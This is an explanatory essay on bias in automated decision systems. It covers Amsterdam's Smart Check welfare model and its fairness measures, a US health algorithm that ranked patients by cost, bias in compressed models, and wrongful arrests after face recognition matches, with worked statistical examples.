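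The records may also mislead because of which applicants they include, even if every label is correct. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch people apply, and 70 applications in each group are faulty. Caseworkers send 100 Dutch applicants for investigation, of whom 47 have faulty applications, and 75 non-Dutch applicants, of whom 45 do. The records of these investigations show a fault rate of 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, although the true rate is 7% in both groups. The caseworkers were harder on the Dutch applicants, sending 53 of them for investigation needlessly, compared with 30 non-Dutch applicants. But a model trained on these records learns to rate non-Dutch applicants as more likely to have faulty applications.

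Something similar may have happened in Amsterdam. In May 2022 the city tested its first model on applications from the previous year, and investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' bias before introducing the model, and found the opposite pattern: they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. This matches the invented example, but nobody has confirmed the explanation, and biased labels could also account for the result on nationality.

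Investigating some applicants at random would show how common faults are among people nobody suspects. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) recommended that municipalities add random samples when they re-examine existing benefits, partly to break feedback loops. But random checks also lead to more investigations of people who have done nothing wrong, which Smart Check was supposed to reduce.

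### Four measures of the same errors

Whether the first model was biased, and against whom, depends on how you count its errors. Lighthouse Reports published four percentages for each group, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, which are enough to work out what happened to every 10,000 people in each.

| Outcome | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and worth investigating | 2,088 | 3,536 |
| Flagged, but not worth investigating | 1,370 | 1,768 |
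| Not flagged, but worth investigating | 2,614 | 2,435 |
| Not flagged, and not worth investigating | 3,928 | 2,261 |

Statistical parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group. The false positive share is the share of the whole group that the model wrongly flags. The false positive rate is the share flagged among only those people whose applications were not worth investigating, so it gives the chance that someone who has done nothing wrong will be flagged. The false discovery rate is the share of flags that are wrong, or one minus precision.

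| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged (for statistical parity) | 3,458 / 10,000 = 34.6% | 5,304 / 10,000 = 53.0% |
| False positive share | 1,370 / 10,000 = 13.7% | 1,768 / 10,000 = 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 1,370 / 5,298 = 25.9% | 1,768 / 4,029 = 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 1,370 / 3,458 = 39.6% | 1,768 / 5,304 = 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures. But it was biased against Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, because a larger share of the flags on them were mistaken.

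The figures describe the original model, before the city tried to correct it, but Lighthouse Reports' text does not specify the dataset. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the others were worth investigating. This fits the training and test data, in which more than half of the applications were labelled that way. But the ratio of the false positive shares, 1.29, also matches the 30% gap in the May 2022 test. Either way, the figures do not come from the live pilot.

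The city chose to equalise the false positive share to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to measure than the false positive rate, because the city only has to investigate the people the model flags and does not need to know how many of the people it did not flag had sound applications.

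But two groups with equal false positive shares can still face unequal risks. If both shares were 13.7% and the base rates stayed at 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, the chance of a sound application being flagged would be 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for non-Dutch applicants. The risk would be higher for non-Dutch applicants because a smaller share of their applications would be sound, while the share wrongly flagged would be the same.

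### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The base rate is the share of a population with the predicted property, in this case being worth investigating. If the base rate is *p* and the false positive rate is *f*, the false positive share is *f* × (1 − *p*). If two groups have different base rates but the same false positive rate, their false positive shares must differ, unless the model never wrongly flags anyone. This is enough to prevent all four measures from being equal between the groups.

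The other three measures can be equal together, but *Fairness Metrics* (2020) shows that equal flagging and equal precision require recall, here the share of problem applications that the model flags, to vary inversely with the base rate. The first model found 44% of the problem applications in the Dutch group. With Amsterdam's base rates, equality on those measures would mean that the model could find only 35% in the non-Dutch group, where problem applications appeared more common.

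The best-known conflict is between precision and error rates. It attracted wide attention through COMPAS, an American tool for assessing the risk posed by criminal defendants. As *Maximal Fairness* (2023) recounts, the news organisation ProPublica criticised COMPAS because its false positive and false negative rates differed between Black and white people. Researchers including Kleinberg and Chouldechova then showed why such differences are hard to avoid. If *r* is recall, then

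precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The same *r* and *f* therefore give different precision when *p* differs. Even if the model had made errors at the Dutch rates in both groups, its false discovery rate would have been 39.6% for the Dutch and 28.2% for the others. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) gives the two exceptions as equal base rates and a model that separates the two kinds of case perfectly. *Maximal Fairness* examined seven common fairness measures and found that at most three can be satisfied at once.

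Removing more features doesn't solve the problem either. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), when base rates differ between groups, removing all information about group membership, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also removes everything that helps predict the outcome.

Reducing bias by one definition does not always increase it by another, although Lighthouse Reports compares fairness to a game of whack-a-mole in which it does. Suppose the city cancelled 22.5% of the non-Dutch flags by lottery. The false positive shares would become equal at 13.7%. The gap in the share flagged would shrink from 18.5 to 6.5 percentage points, the gap in false positive rates would shrink from 18.0 to 8.1, and the false discovery rates would stay the same. The lottery would have other drawbacks, because the city would miss some applications that deserved investigation and a lottery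 based on nationality would raise legal problems. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes research on 18 real datasets that found many models with only small gaps on measures that cannot all be exactly equal.

So a city can't use the theorem to justify a large gap or to choose a measure of fairness. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), for example, argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness at all.

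### How reweighting changed the model

The team expected the project to end if it couldn't remove the model's bias against migrants, and it tried reweighting. Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error on past records, and reweighting makes some records count for more in that total. The city gave more weight to Western applicants labelled worth investigating and non-Western applicants labelled not worth investigating. It gave less weight to Western applicants labelled not worth investigating and non-Western applicants labelled worth investigating. It didn't change the labels or add nationality to the model's features.

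Suppose the records cover 100 Western applicants, 47 of whom are worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom are. The overall rate is 53.5%. A common method chooses weights that give both groups this rate.

| Applicants | Number | Weight of each | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 47 | 1.14 | 53.5 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 53 | 0.88 | 46.5 |
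| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.89 | 53.5 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 1.16 | 46.5 |

In the weighted records, non-Western nationality is no longer associated with a higher rate of problems, so a feature that helped the model mainly because it was more common among non-Western applicants loses most of its value for predicting problems.

Removing the difference between the groups treats it as an error in the records. That makes sense if biased labels or selection produced the difference, but it makes predictions less accurate if the difference was real. The records alone cannot show which is true.

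After reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share in testing, as the city had wanted. Internal tests also showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. The city wrote in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

After reweighting, the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened substantially, and the bias against men persisted. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than people without children, and reweighting increased the difference. The city did not notice this because it had not checked parenthood in its bias analysis.

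Lighthouse Reports doesn't explain how a correction for nationality harmed parents. It could have happened if parents were common among the Western applicants labelled worth investigating, because giving those records more weight would make parenthood, or features that go with it, look riskier. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned of a related problem in a letter to officials. He wrote that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall while the model still discriminated against migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes. Such biases are also harder to detect, because each finer division leaves fewer people to test.

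### The live pilot

Lighthouse Reports says the live pilot ran from June to August 2023, although openresearch.amsterdam, a city website, gives April as the start. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The model flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The bias by nationality had reversed, and Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' analysis found that applicants with children also fared worse than others.

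Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. But he conceded that the city could not definitively rule out discrimination. Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, told the council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

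### From a 47% base rate to 7%

The model was trained on a very different population than the one it had to screen. More than half of its training records were labelled "worth investigating", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A model can have the same error rates in both populations and still be much less useful in one of them.

The Dutch group's figures show how large the effect could be. In the published data, the model had a recall of 44.4% and a false positive rate of 25.9%. The table keeps both rates fixed and changes only the base rate.

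| Per 10,000 applicants | Base rate 47% | Base rate 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 2,088 | 311 |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,370 | 2,405 |
| All flags | 3,458 | 2,716 |
| Precision | 60% | 11% |

Precision falls from about 60% to about 11% with the same model, because there are far fewer faulty applications to find and far more sound ones to flag by mistake. The model would also flag 27% of applicants, almost four times as many as the caseworkers did.

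The 7% base rate is an assumption, because nobody has measured the true rate. It is the share of applications that caseworkers flagged. Many of those flags were mistaken, which suggests a lower rate, but caseworkers must also have missed some faulty applications, which suggests a higher one. The Participation Council, an advisory committee that includes benefit recipients, put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%. That figure leaves out honest mistakes, which also count as "worth investigating", but at a base rate of 3% the same calculation gives a precision of 5%.

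The real drop was probably smaller. In the pilot, the model's flags were about as accurate as the caseworkers' had been, and far more than 11% of the caseworkers' flags were probably right. The assumption of fixed error rates is probably too pessimistic. Everyone in the training records had already aroused someone's suspicion, and sound applications that never aroused suspicion should be easier for a model to clear.

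Even so, the calculation helps to explain why the model flagged too many people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low for the pilot and that raising it would have fixed this. With a higher threshold, the model would flag fewer people but also miss more faulty applications. For half of the flags to be right at a 7% base rate, with recall unchanged, the false positive rate would have to fall from 26% to about 3%. Raising the threshold alone could not do that, because it would also lower recall.

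### Why the bias might have reversed

A lower base rate alone does not explain why the bias changed direction. The reweighted model had treated Western and non-Western applicants almost equally in testing, so something other than the model must have contributed to the difference in the pilot. Applicants in the summer of 2023 may have differed from earlier ones in ways that affected the features. Lighthouse Reports had results for both versions of the model on three datasets and still found the reversal hard to explain.

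Chance may account for part of the gap between women and men. If the model had wrongly flagged 120 of 800 women and 98 of 800 men, women would have been 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, as in the pilot. But even if the model treated the sexes alike, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in nine. These counts are invented, and the same 22% would be stronger evidence of bias if the model had made more mistakes in total. But the published percentages have no margins of error, so Groot Wassink's later description of "enormous bias" may be too strong.

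The investigators' judgements may also have affected the result. A flag counts as wrong when an investigator decides that the application didn't need a closer look. If investigators search migrants' files more thoroughly, they will find more problems there, and fewer flags on migrants will count as wrong. The same model would then look biased against the Dutch. This could explain a reversal only if the investigators or their standards changed, because a constant habit would have affected the earlier tests too.

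The available data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to officials, who ran them and returned totals for each group. The journalists had to trust these totals, though they saw no sign that anyone had altered them. The city failed to reproduce its original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding would explain, though the overall findings were similar.

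Accounts of the pilot also conflict. Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the manual process, so the city had nothing to compare it against. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the finding that the model was no better than caseworkers relies on figures from an earlier period.

### Whether the city should have tried

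The strongest argument for Smart Check was the weaknesses of the process it was meant to replace. Until 2007 the city visited every applicant at home, and Bodaar wanted checks only for people who needed them. In October 2023, shortly before the project ended, the city executive defended algorithms in general, arguing in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023) that a well-designed algorithm can be more objective than a caseworker and that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in algorithms.

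Bias remained after the project ended because the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that returning to caseworkers was also a decision. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times.

This argument justifies comparing the model fairly with caseworkers, but it doesn't justify continuing to use the model. In the pilot, the model flagged more people than caseworkers did and showed no sign of being more accurate. A model also makes the same kinds of errors with every applicant, whereas errors vary from one caseworker to another. This consistency makes a model's bias easier to measure and correct, but until someone corrects it, applicants can't avoid it by getting a different caseworker.

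The Participation Council opposed the project from the start. Its objections led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. It argued that screening every applicant was disproportionate when there was so little fraud. De Zwart went further and doubted that a government may legitimately use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, an objection that greater accuracy would not answer.

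Surveys in other countries suggest that the council's distrust was not unusual. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, who chose between a slower decision by a human and a faster one by AI with more wrongful rejections. Benefit recipients were more reluctant than others to accept the AI. Non-recipients overestimated recipients' trust in it, even when paid for accurate guesses. Offering a right of appeal to a human made little difference. A city that relies on general public opinion could therefore misjudge what applicants will accept.

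Amnesty International wants a ban on all risk-profiling algorithms in government, and wants public bodies to stop using them even before a ban, as van Trigt reported in *Amnesty International* (2026). Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews such systems, would allow them for welfare under strict conditions. The conditions matter because the harm from a wrong flag depends heavily on what happens next. In Amsterdam a flag could lead to a home visit, and a city spokesperson said that national law obliges municipalities to punish people who make mistakes. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Such a model might be wrong just as often, but the people it wrongly flagged would get an unnecessary letter rather than an investigation.

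## A health programme that ranked patients by cost

In Amsterdam, officials' judgements may have biased the records the model learned from. A care programme in the United States had largely accurate records and a model that predicted its target well. Black patients still had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score, because the target, cost, was the wrong thing to predict.

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. These places are expensive, so the health systems use software to find the patients likely to need the most care. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of them. Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased,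 reduces care for black patients*, citing the Wall Street Journal, names the seller as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

Obermeyer and colleagues had access to the model's inputs, its scores and what later happened to the patients, which outside researchers rarely get. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The model used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical costs in the next. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

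### Equal scores, unequal illness

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

The score did, however, predict costs with little racial bias. Black patients with a median score went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and the figures were also close among the highest scores. The two findings are consistent because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, by an average of $1,801 a year for the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons,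 including transport, child care, mistrust of doctors and the way doctors treat Black patients. They cite a randomised trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

An audit that compared only the share of each group selected, one of the fairness measures in Amsterdam's case, could easily have missed the problem. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the top threshold, because they were sicker on average. From those figures, an auditor might have concluded that the model favoured them.

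### Three patients and two places

Suppose a programme has two places and three candidates. Ann and Beth are equally ill, but Beth lives far from the clinic and skips some specialist appointments, so her care costs $1,800 a year less than Ann's. Carol is less ill than either. The model predicts next year's costs perfectly.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Cost | Rank by cost | Rank by illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
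| Ann | 5 | $12,000 | 1 | 1 (tied) |
| Beth | 5 | $10,200 | 3 | 1 (tied) |
| Carol | 4 | $11,000 | 2 | 3 |

If the programme ranks by cost, Ann and Carol get the places, but ranking by illness would give Carol's place to Beth. A more accurate model would not help Beth, since this one makes no errors about cost. She is harmed because the programme treats a forecast of spending as a measure of need. An insurer could use the same scores to set next year's budget without harming her.

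### The same records with a different target

The best-known figure from the 2019 study is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers got this figure by simulating swaps between patients, not by changing the model's target. They replaced a healthier White patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps relied on illnesses recorded during the year that the score was meant to predict, which no programme could know in advance. The 46.5% therefore measures the size of the disparity, and a better model would probably not reach it.

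To test the effect of the prediction target, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients, again without race as an input, that differed only in what they predicted. They then examined the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
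| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share, from 14.1% to 26.7%. (The commercial model's figure was 17.7%, which differs from the starting point here because that model had learned from national data.) This is about as clean a test of one design choice as exists for a real service, since the patients, inputs and training method all stayed the same.

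The patients chosen by the illness model accounted for a smaller share of total spending than those chosen by the cost model, but for almost as much of the avoidable spending, which comes from emergency visits and hospital stays. Such programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, so a hospital would lose little of the potential savings by choosing the sickest patients.

A count of chronic conditions is an imperfect target too. Doctors can record illness only in patients they see, so the count probably understates need among people with poor access to care. It also measures how ill people are, while the programme is meant for those who would benefit from it. These may be different people if extra appointments would not help some of the sickest patients.

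Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. The researchers credit doctors with redressing a small part of the bias, but the difference was not statistically significant in their test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

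### Whether fair data would be enough

In June 2020, researchers argued publicly about whether bias in AI is a problem of data. According to The Gradient, an online publication about AI, the argument began with PULSE, a tool that turns blurred photographs into sharp ones. It had turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that such systems "are biased when data is biased", and that the same tool trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, objected that biased datasets don't account for all the harms of AI.

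LeCun argued that data are the primary source of bias in modern systems, but denied having said they were the only one. He listed four others: the features, the model's architecture, the objective and the way people deploy the system. Engineers used to design a model's features by hand, which let in their own biases, whereas neural networks now learn features from raw inputs. LeCun was probably right that data were the main cause of the bias in PULSE, which had learned from mostly white faces. But somebody still has to choose what a network should predict, and that choice was the mistake in the health programme.

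Even with the target fixed, somebody must decide how to penalise errors, as El Mahdi El Mhamdi pointed out in the same argument. Suppose a blurred face matches ten people equally well, seven with a skin brightness of 80 and three with a brightness of 30. A model that minimises the average squared error will guess the mean, 65. A model that minimises the average absolute error will guess the median, 80, and the three darker people do not affect its guess. El Mhamdi expected squared error to produce the whiter faces, whereas here absolute error does, but the example still shows that the choice of penalty can change the output when the data stay the same.

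Accurate data can also lead to discrimination without any machine learning. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, describes how Toronto-area school boards that were short of teachers assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. The list of names was accurate, so correcting the data could not have prevented the delay.

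Biased decisions do not always produce a model with the same bias. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) considers managers who discriminate against African-American applicants by holding them to a higher standard. Because of this stricter selection, the African-American applicants they hire look better in the performance records. A model that learns from those records would choose more African-American applicants than if the managers had been fair. Stricter selection may also have made Dutch applicants look better in the Amsterdam records.

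Sara Hooker, who had studied the problem at Google, argued more broadly against relying on fixing the data in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* (2021). Repairing a dataset requires knowing beforehand which attributes will lead to harm and having reliable labels for them. *Bias in the Machine?*, which restates the argument, adds that developers rarely have either. Hooker also argued that ordinary design choices, such as how long to train a model and whether to use differential privacy, affect accuracy for groups with few examples. Differential privacy protects individuals by limiting how much any one person's record can influence a model, but a small group's patterns rest on few records, so the model may lose them first.

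### Shrinking a model while the data stay the same

Compression reduces the computing resources needed to run a model. One method, pruning, deletes many of the model's numerical weights, usually the smallest. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, used pruning to vary the algorithm while keeping the data fixed. They trained models to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph was blond. Blond women made up 14% of the training photographs and blond men only 0.85%. They trained 30 models at each level of pruning to make sure differences did not come from the randomness of training.

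Deleting 95% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. The rates below are converted from the changes the researchers reported for each group relative to the full model.

| Error | Group | Full model | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | Young | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| Any error | Not young | 5.7% | 7.8% |
| Wrongly labelled blond | Men | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Wrongly labelled blond | Women | 4.1% | 4.4% |
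| Blond, but missed | Men | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Blond, but missed | Women | 19.1% | 26.8% |

The researchers emphasised that false positives rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women, but the men's rate started very low and rose by only half a percentage point. Missed blonds increased more among women by either measure. The evidence is clearer for age, where the gap in total errors grew from about 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points, to the disadvantage of the less common group.

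So an algorithmic choice can shift errors towards some groups even when the data don't change. This is probably because training rewards a low total error, so a model with less capacity keeps the patterns that help with many photographs and loses those that help with few. The harm therefore also depends on how rare a group is in the data, and the experiment only partly supports each side of the dispute. Because the algorithmic choice and the data interact, dividing the blame between them raises the same attribution problem as the hiring example with two biases.

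*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) found that models could lose up to 90% of their weights without becoming more biased, if they were pruned with a suitable method and trained further, so bias can also depend on how developers choose to compress a model.

### Compressed language models

Results on language models are mixed. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested quantization, which compresses a model by storing its numbers less precisely. In one test, they asked questions that the accompanying text didn't answer, so a model with no stereotypes should favour no particular answer. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had a bias score of 3.8 before compression. With three-bit weights the score rose to 13.0, but the model had also become much worse in general, with accuracy on a broad knowledge test falling from 63% to 43%. Milder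 eight-bit compression gives clearer evidence, because the bias score still rose to between 5.3 and 5.9 while accuracy stayed between 62% and 66%. A larger model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, hardly changed on the bias test. Across the models, compression tended to reduce toxic language and mostly left the differences between demographic groups unchanged.

A speech recognition study is a closer parallel to the blond-hair experiment. For *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar built a system in which an audio encoder, the part that processes sound, feeds a language model that writes the transcript. They then removed layers from the encoder without changing the language model or training data. Removing two of the 32 layers lowered the overall word error rate from 21.6% to 21.1%, which looks like an improvement, but raised the rate for Black speakers from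 27.2% to 28.1%.

| Layers removed | All speakers | Asian speakers | Black speakers | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 13.7% | 27.2% | 13.5 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 13.1% | 28.1% | 15.0 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 25.2% | 16.3% | 34.3% | 18.0 | 2.10 |
| 8 | 37.6% | 26.5% | 51.0% | 24.5 | 1.92 |

With eight layers pruned, the gap in error rates between Black and Asian speakers had nearly doubled in percentage points, while the ratio of the two rates was slightly lower than before pruning. Whether heavy pruning made the system less fair depends on which measure matters. The percentage-point gap seems more relevant to someone trying to use the transcript, because each point is another wrong word in every hundred.

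The small rise after two layers is less certain. Kolluri and colleagues trained each version only once, so their significance test accounts for the choice of recordings but not for random variation between training runs. In the same step, the error rate for Native American speakers unexpectedly fell by 2.5 points. On another collection of recordings, in English, Danish and Dutch, the gaps between accents did not clearly widen.

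### A fault of data or of design

The health programme's use of cost as a label could count as a problem with either the data or the algorithm. Labels are part of the training data, and Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that "we must change the data we feed the algorithm". But the costs were real, and predicting them was a design choice. Matsumoto and Ema's three kinds of bias don't settle where a label belongs, although bias that comes from a design choice fits algorithmic bias best.

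The answer matters because it affects which repair a team tries. If the team blames the data, it may collect claims from more Black patients or correct billing errors. The model would then predict costs more accurately, but Beth would still come third. If the team blames the algorithm, it may change the training procedure, for instance by forcing scores to be unrelated to race. Obermeyer and colleagues considered this unnecessary. It could also do harm, because Black patients in the study were sicker on average and a fair score should reflect that.

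A new label made from existing records removed most of the disparity. The software's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then kept the same patients, inputs and training process, but replaced cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

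A practical test for a design fault is whether a better label was already available. If one was, as here, the developer can fix the problem by choosing that label, so it makes sense to call it a design fault. If not, someone has to collect the missing data. Amsterdam had this problem with applicants whom caseworkers had never suspected.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* attributes the failure to the mismatch between health need and the cost used to represent it, rather than to model bias "in the conventional sense". Cost would have passed conventional checks, which test whether a measure is reliable and predicts well, so somebody has to question the choice of target before training starts.

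Another remedy, outside the software, would be to give equally ill patients equal care, which would make cost a much fairer guide to need. This would take far longer than changing a label, but it would also help patients whom no programme selects.

Stinson separates where a bias is located from who is responsible for it. Placing the fault in the target doesn't show that the developer was careless. Cost was the industry's standard target, and the Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted it, though this has been a much weaker excuse since 2019.

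### Tools and rules since 2019

The 2019 paper ended with only a plan to build the new label into a later version of the product. Other companies took notice, including Milliman (2020), which tested its own risk models for the same bias. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a method meant to make the fault easier to find by comparing possible targets before a developer commits to one. In the health-cost case, AEquity identified the fairest of the three targets using data from only 1,024 patients, 3% of those available.

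According to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, Congress asked the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality in 2020 to review health algorithms based on race and ethnicity. Some tools use race directly, such as a kidney function formula that included an adjustment for Black patients. A search for such tools would have missed the cost model, which had no information about race.

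A federal rule on discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, published in the Federal Register (2024), has a section on "patient care decision support tools". According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, the term covers anything that supports clinical decisions, from software to a paper flowchart for sorting patients by urgency. Hospitals and other covered organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify such tools, and had until 1 May 2025 to comply. The American College of Radiology warned around then that enforcement had become uncertain because the health department was reorganising and had taken some of its guidance offline.

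In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity, but not the section on decision tools. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed in June that the remaining provisions were still in force.

The rule places duties on the organisation that uses a tool, but the company that built the tool usually chooses what it predicts. A hospital that discovers another tool predicting cost can stop using the scores or ask its doctors to look for sicker patients further down the list, but it needs the developer's help to change what the tool predicts.

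## Arrests that followed a face recognition match

Police who run a face recognition search have more control over the result than a hospital that buys a risk score, because they choose the picture and decide what to do with the people the software suggests. When a search leads to the arrest of the wrong person, the lawsuit usually concerns those decisions at least as much as the software.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to mistaken matches as of March 2026. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) puts the number at over a dozen in recent years. Neither count is an error rate, which would also require knowing the number of searches and undiscovered mistakes.

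### From a picture to a warrant

A face recognition model turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two such lists are. In a police search, the software compares a picture of an unknown suspect, called the probe image, with every photograph in a database. The database may hold mugshots, driving licence photographs or pictures from social media. Eight steps lead from the probe image to an arrest warrant, and each can fail differently.

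| Step | What can go wrong | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| An investigator chooses a probe image | The picture is blurred, or shows someone other than the offender | Input |
| The software searches a database | The offender is not in it, or it holds many people who look like the offender | Input |
| The model scores each comparison | Two strangers get a high score | Model, training data |
| A threshold removes low scores | It is too low and lets strangers through, or too high and removes the offender | Output |
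| The software ranks the candidates | The top candidate looks like an answer, even if the score is weak | Output |
| The investigator reads the list | The investigator takes a resemblance for an identity | User |
| The investigator looks for other evidence | Nobody looks, or the new evidence depends on the same resemblance | User, usage environment |
| A judge considers a warrant | The officer's account leaves out the weaknesses | User, usage environment |

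The model runs in the third step. Any of the last three steps could stop a false match from becoming an arrest, but all three depend on what the investigator does.

### Ten false candidates in one search

Suppose a model wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. That would be an excellent rate for unlocking a phone, which compares one face with one owner. A search of ten million photographs makes ten million comparisons, so it produces on average

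10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 false candidates.

If the offender is in the database and the model finds the right photograph, the investigator sees about eleven candidates, one of them correct. If the offender is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, however good the model is. The investigator can't tell from the list alone which of these has happened. If the errors are independent, only about one in 22,000 searches of this size would return no false candidates.

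A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more offenders. Suppose it cuts the false match rate to one in a billion, so that ten in every thousand searches produce a false candidate, but the model now finds only 80% of the offenders who are in the database. How far an investigator can trust a candidate then depends on how often the offender is in the database.

| Offender is in the database | Correct candidates per 1,000 searches | False candidates per 1,000 searches | Share of candidates who are correct |
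|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 400 | 10 | 98% |
| 10% of the time | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| 1% of the time | 8 | 10 | 44% |

The model and the threshold are the same in all three rows. The results differ because the base rate differs, as it did with Amsterdam's welfare applications, though here police can rarely know the rate. A larger database is more likely to contain the offender, but it also contains more lookalikes, many of whom will live far from the crime.

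### A score of 93%

Robert Dillon's arrest in Florida suggests that people can easily read too much into a match score. Police were looking for a man who had allegedly tried to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. According to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology* (2026), Dillon alleges that officers put poor-quality surveillance images into face recognition software and got "a 93% match". They arrested him in 2024, and the state attorney's office dropped the case weeks later.

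A similarity score of 93% means that the lists of numbers computed from two photographs are close, on a scale the developer chose, not that there is a 93% chance the photographs show the same man. If one stranger in a million scored 93% or more against the probe image, a database of ten million would contain about ten such people. On that evidence alone, Dillon's chance of being the offender would be at most one in eleven, and zero if the offender was not in the database.

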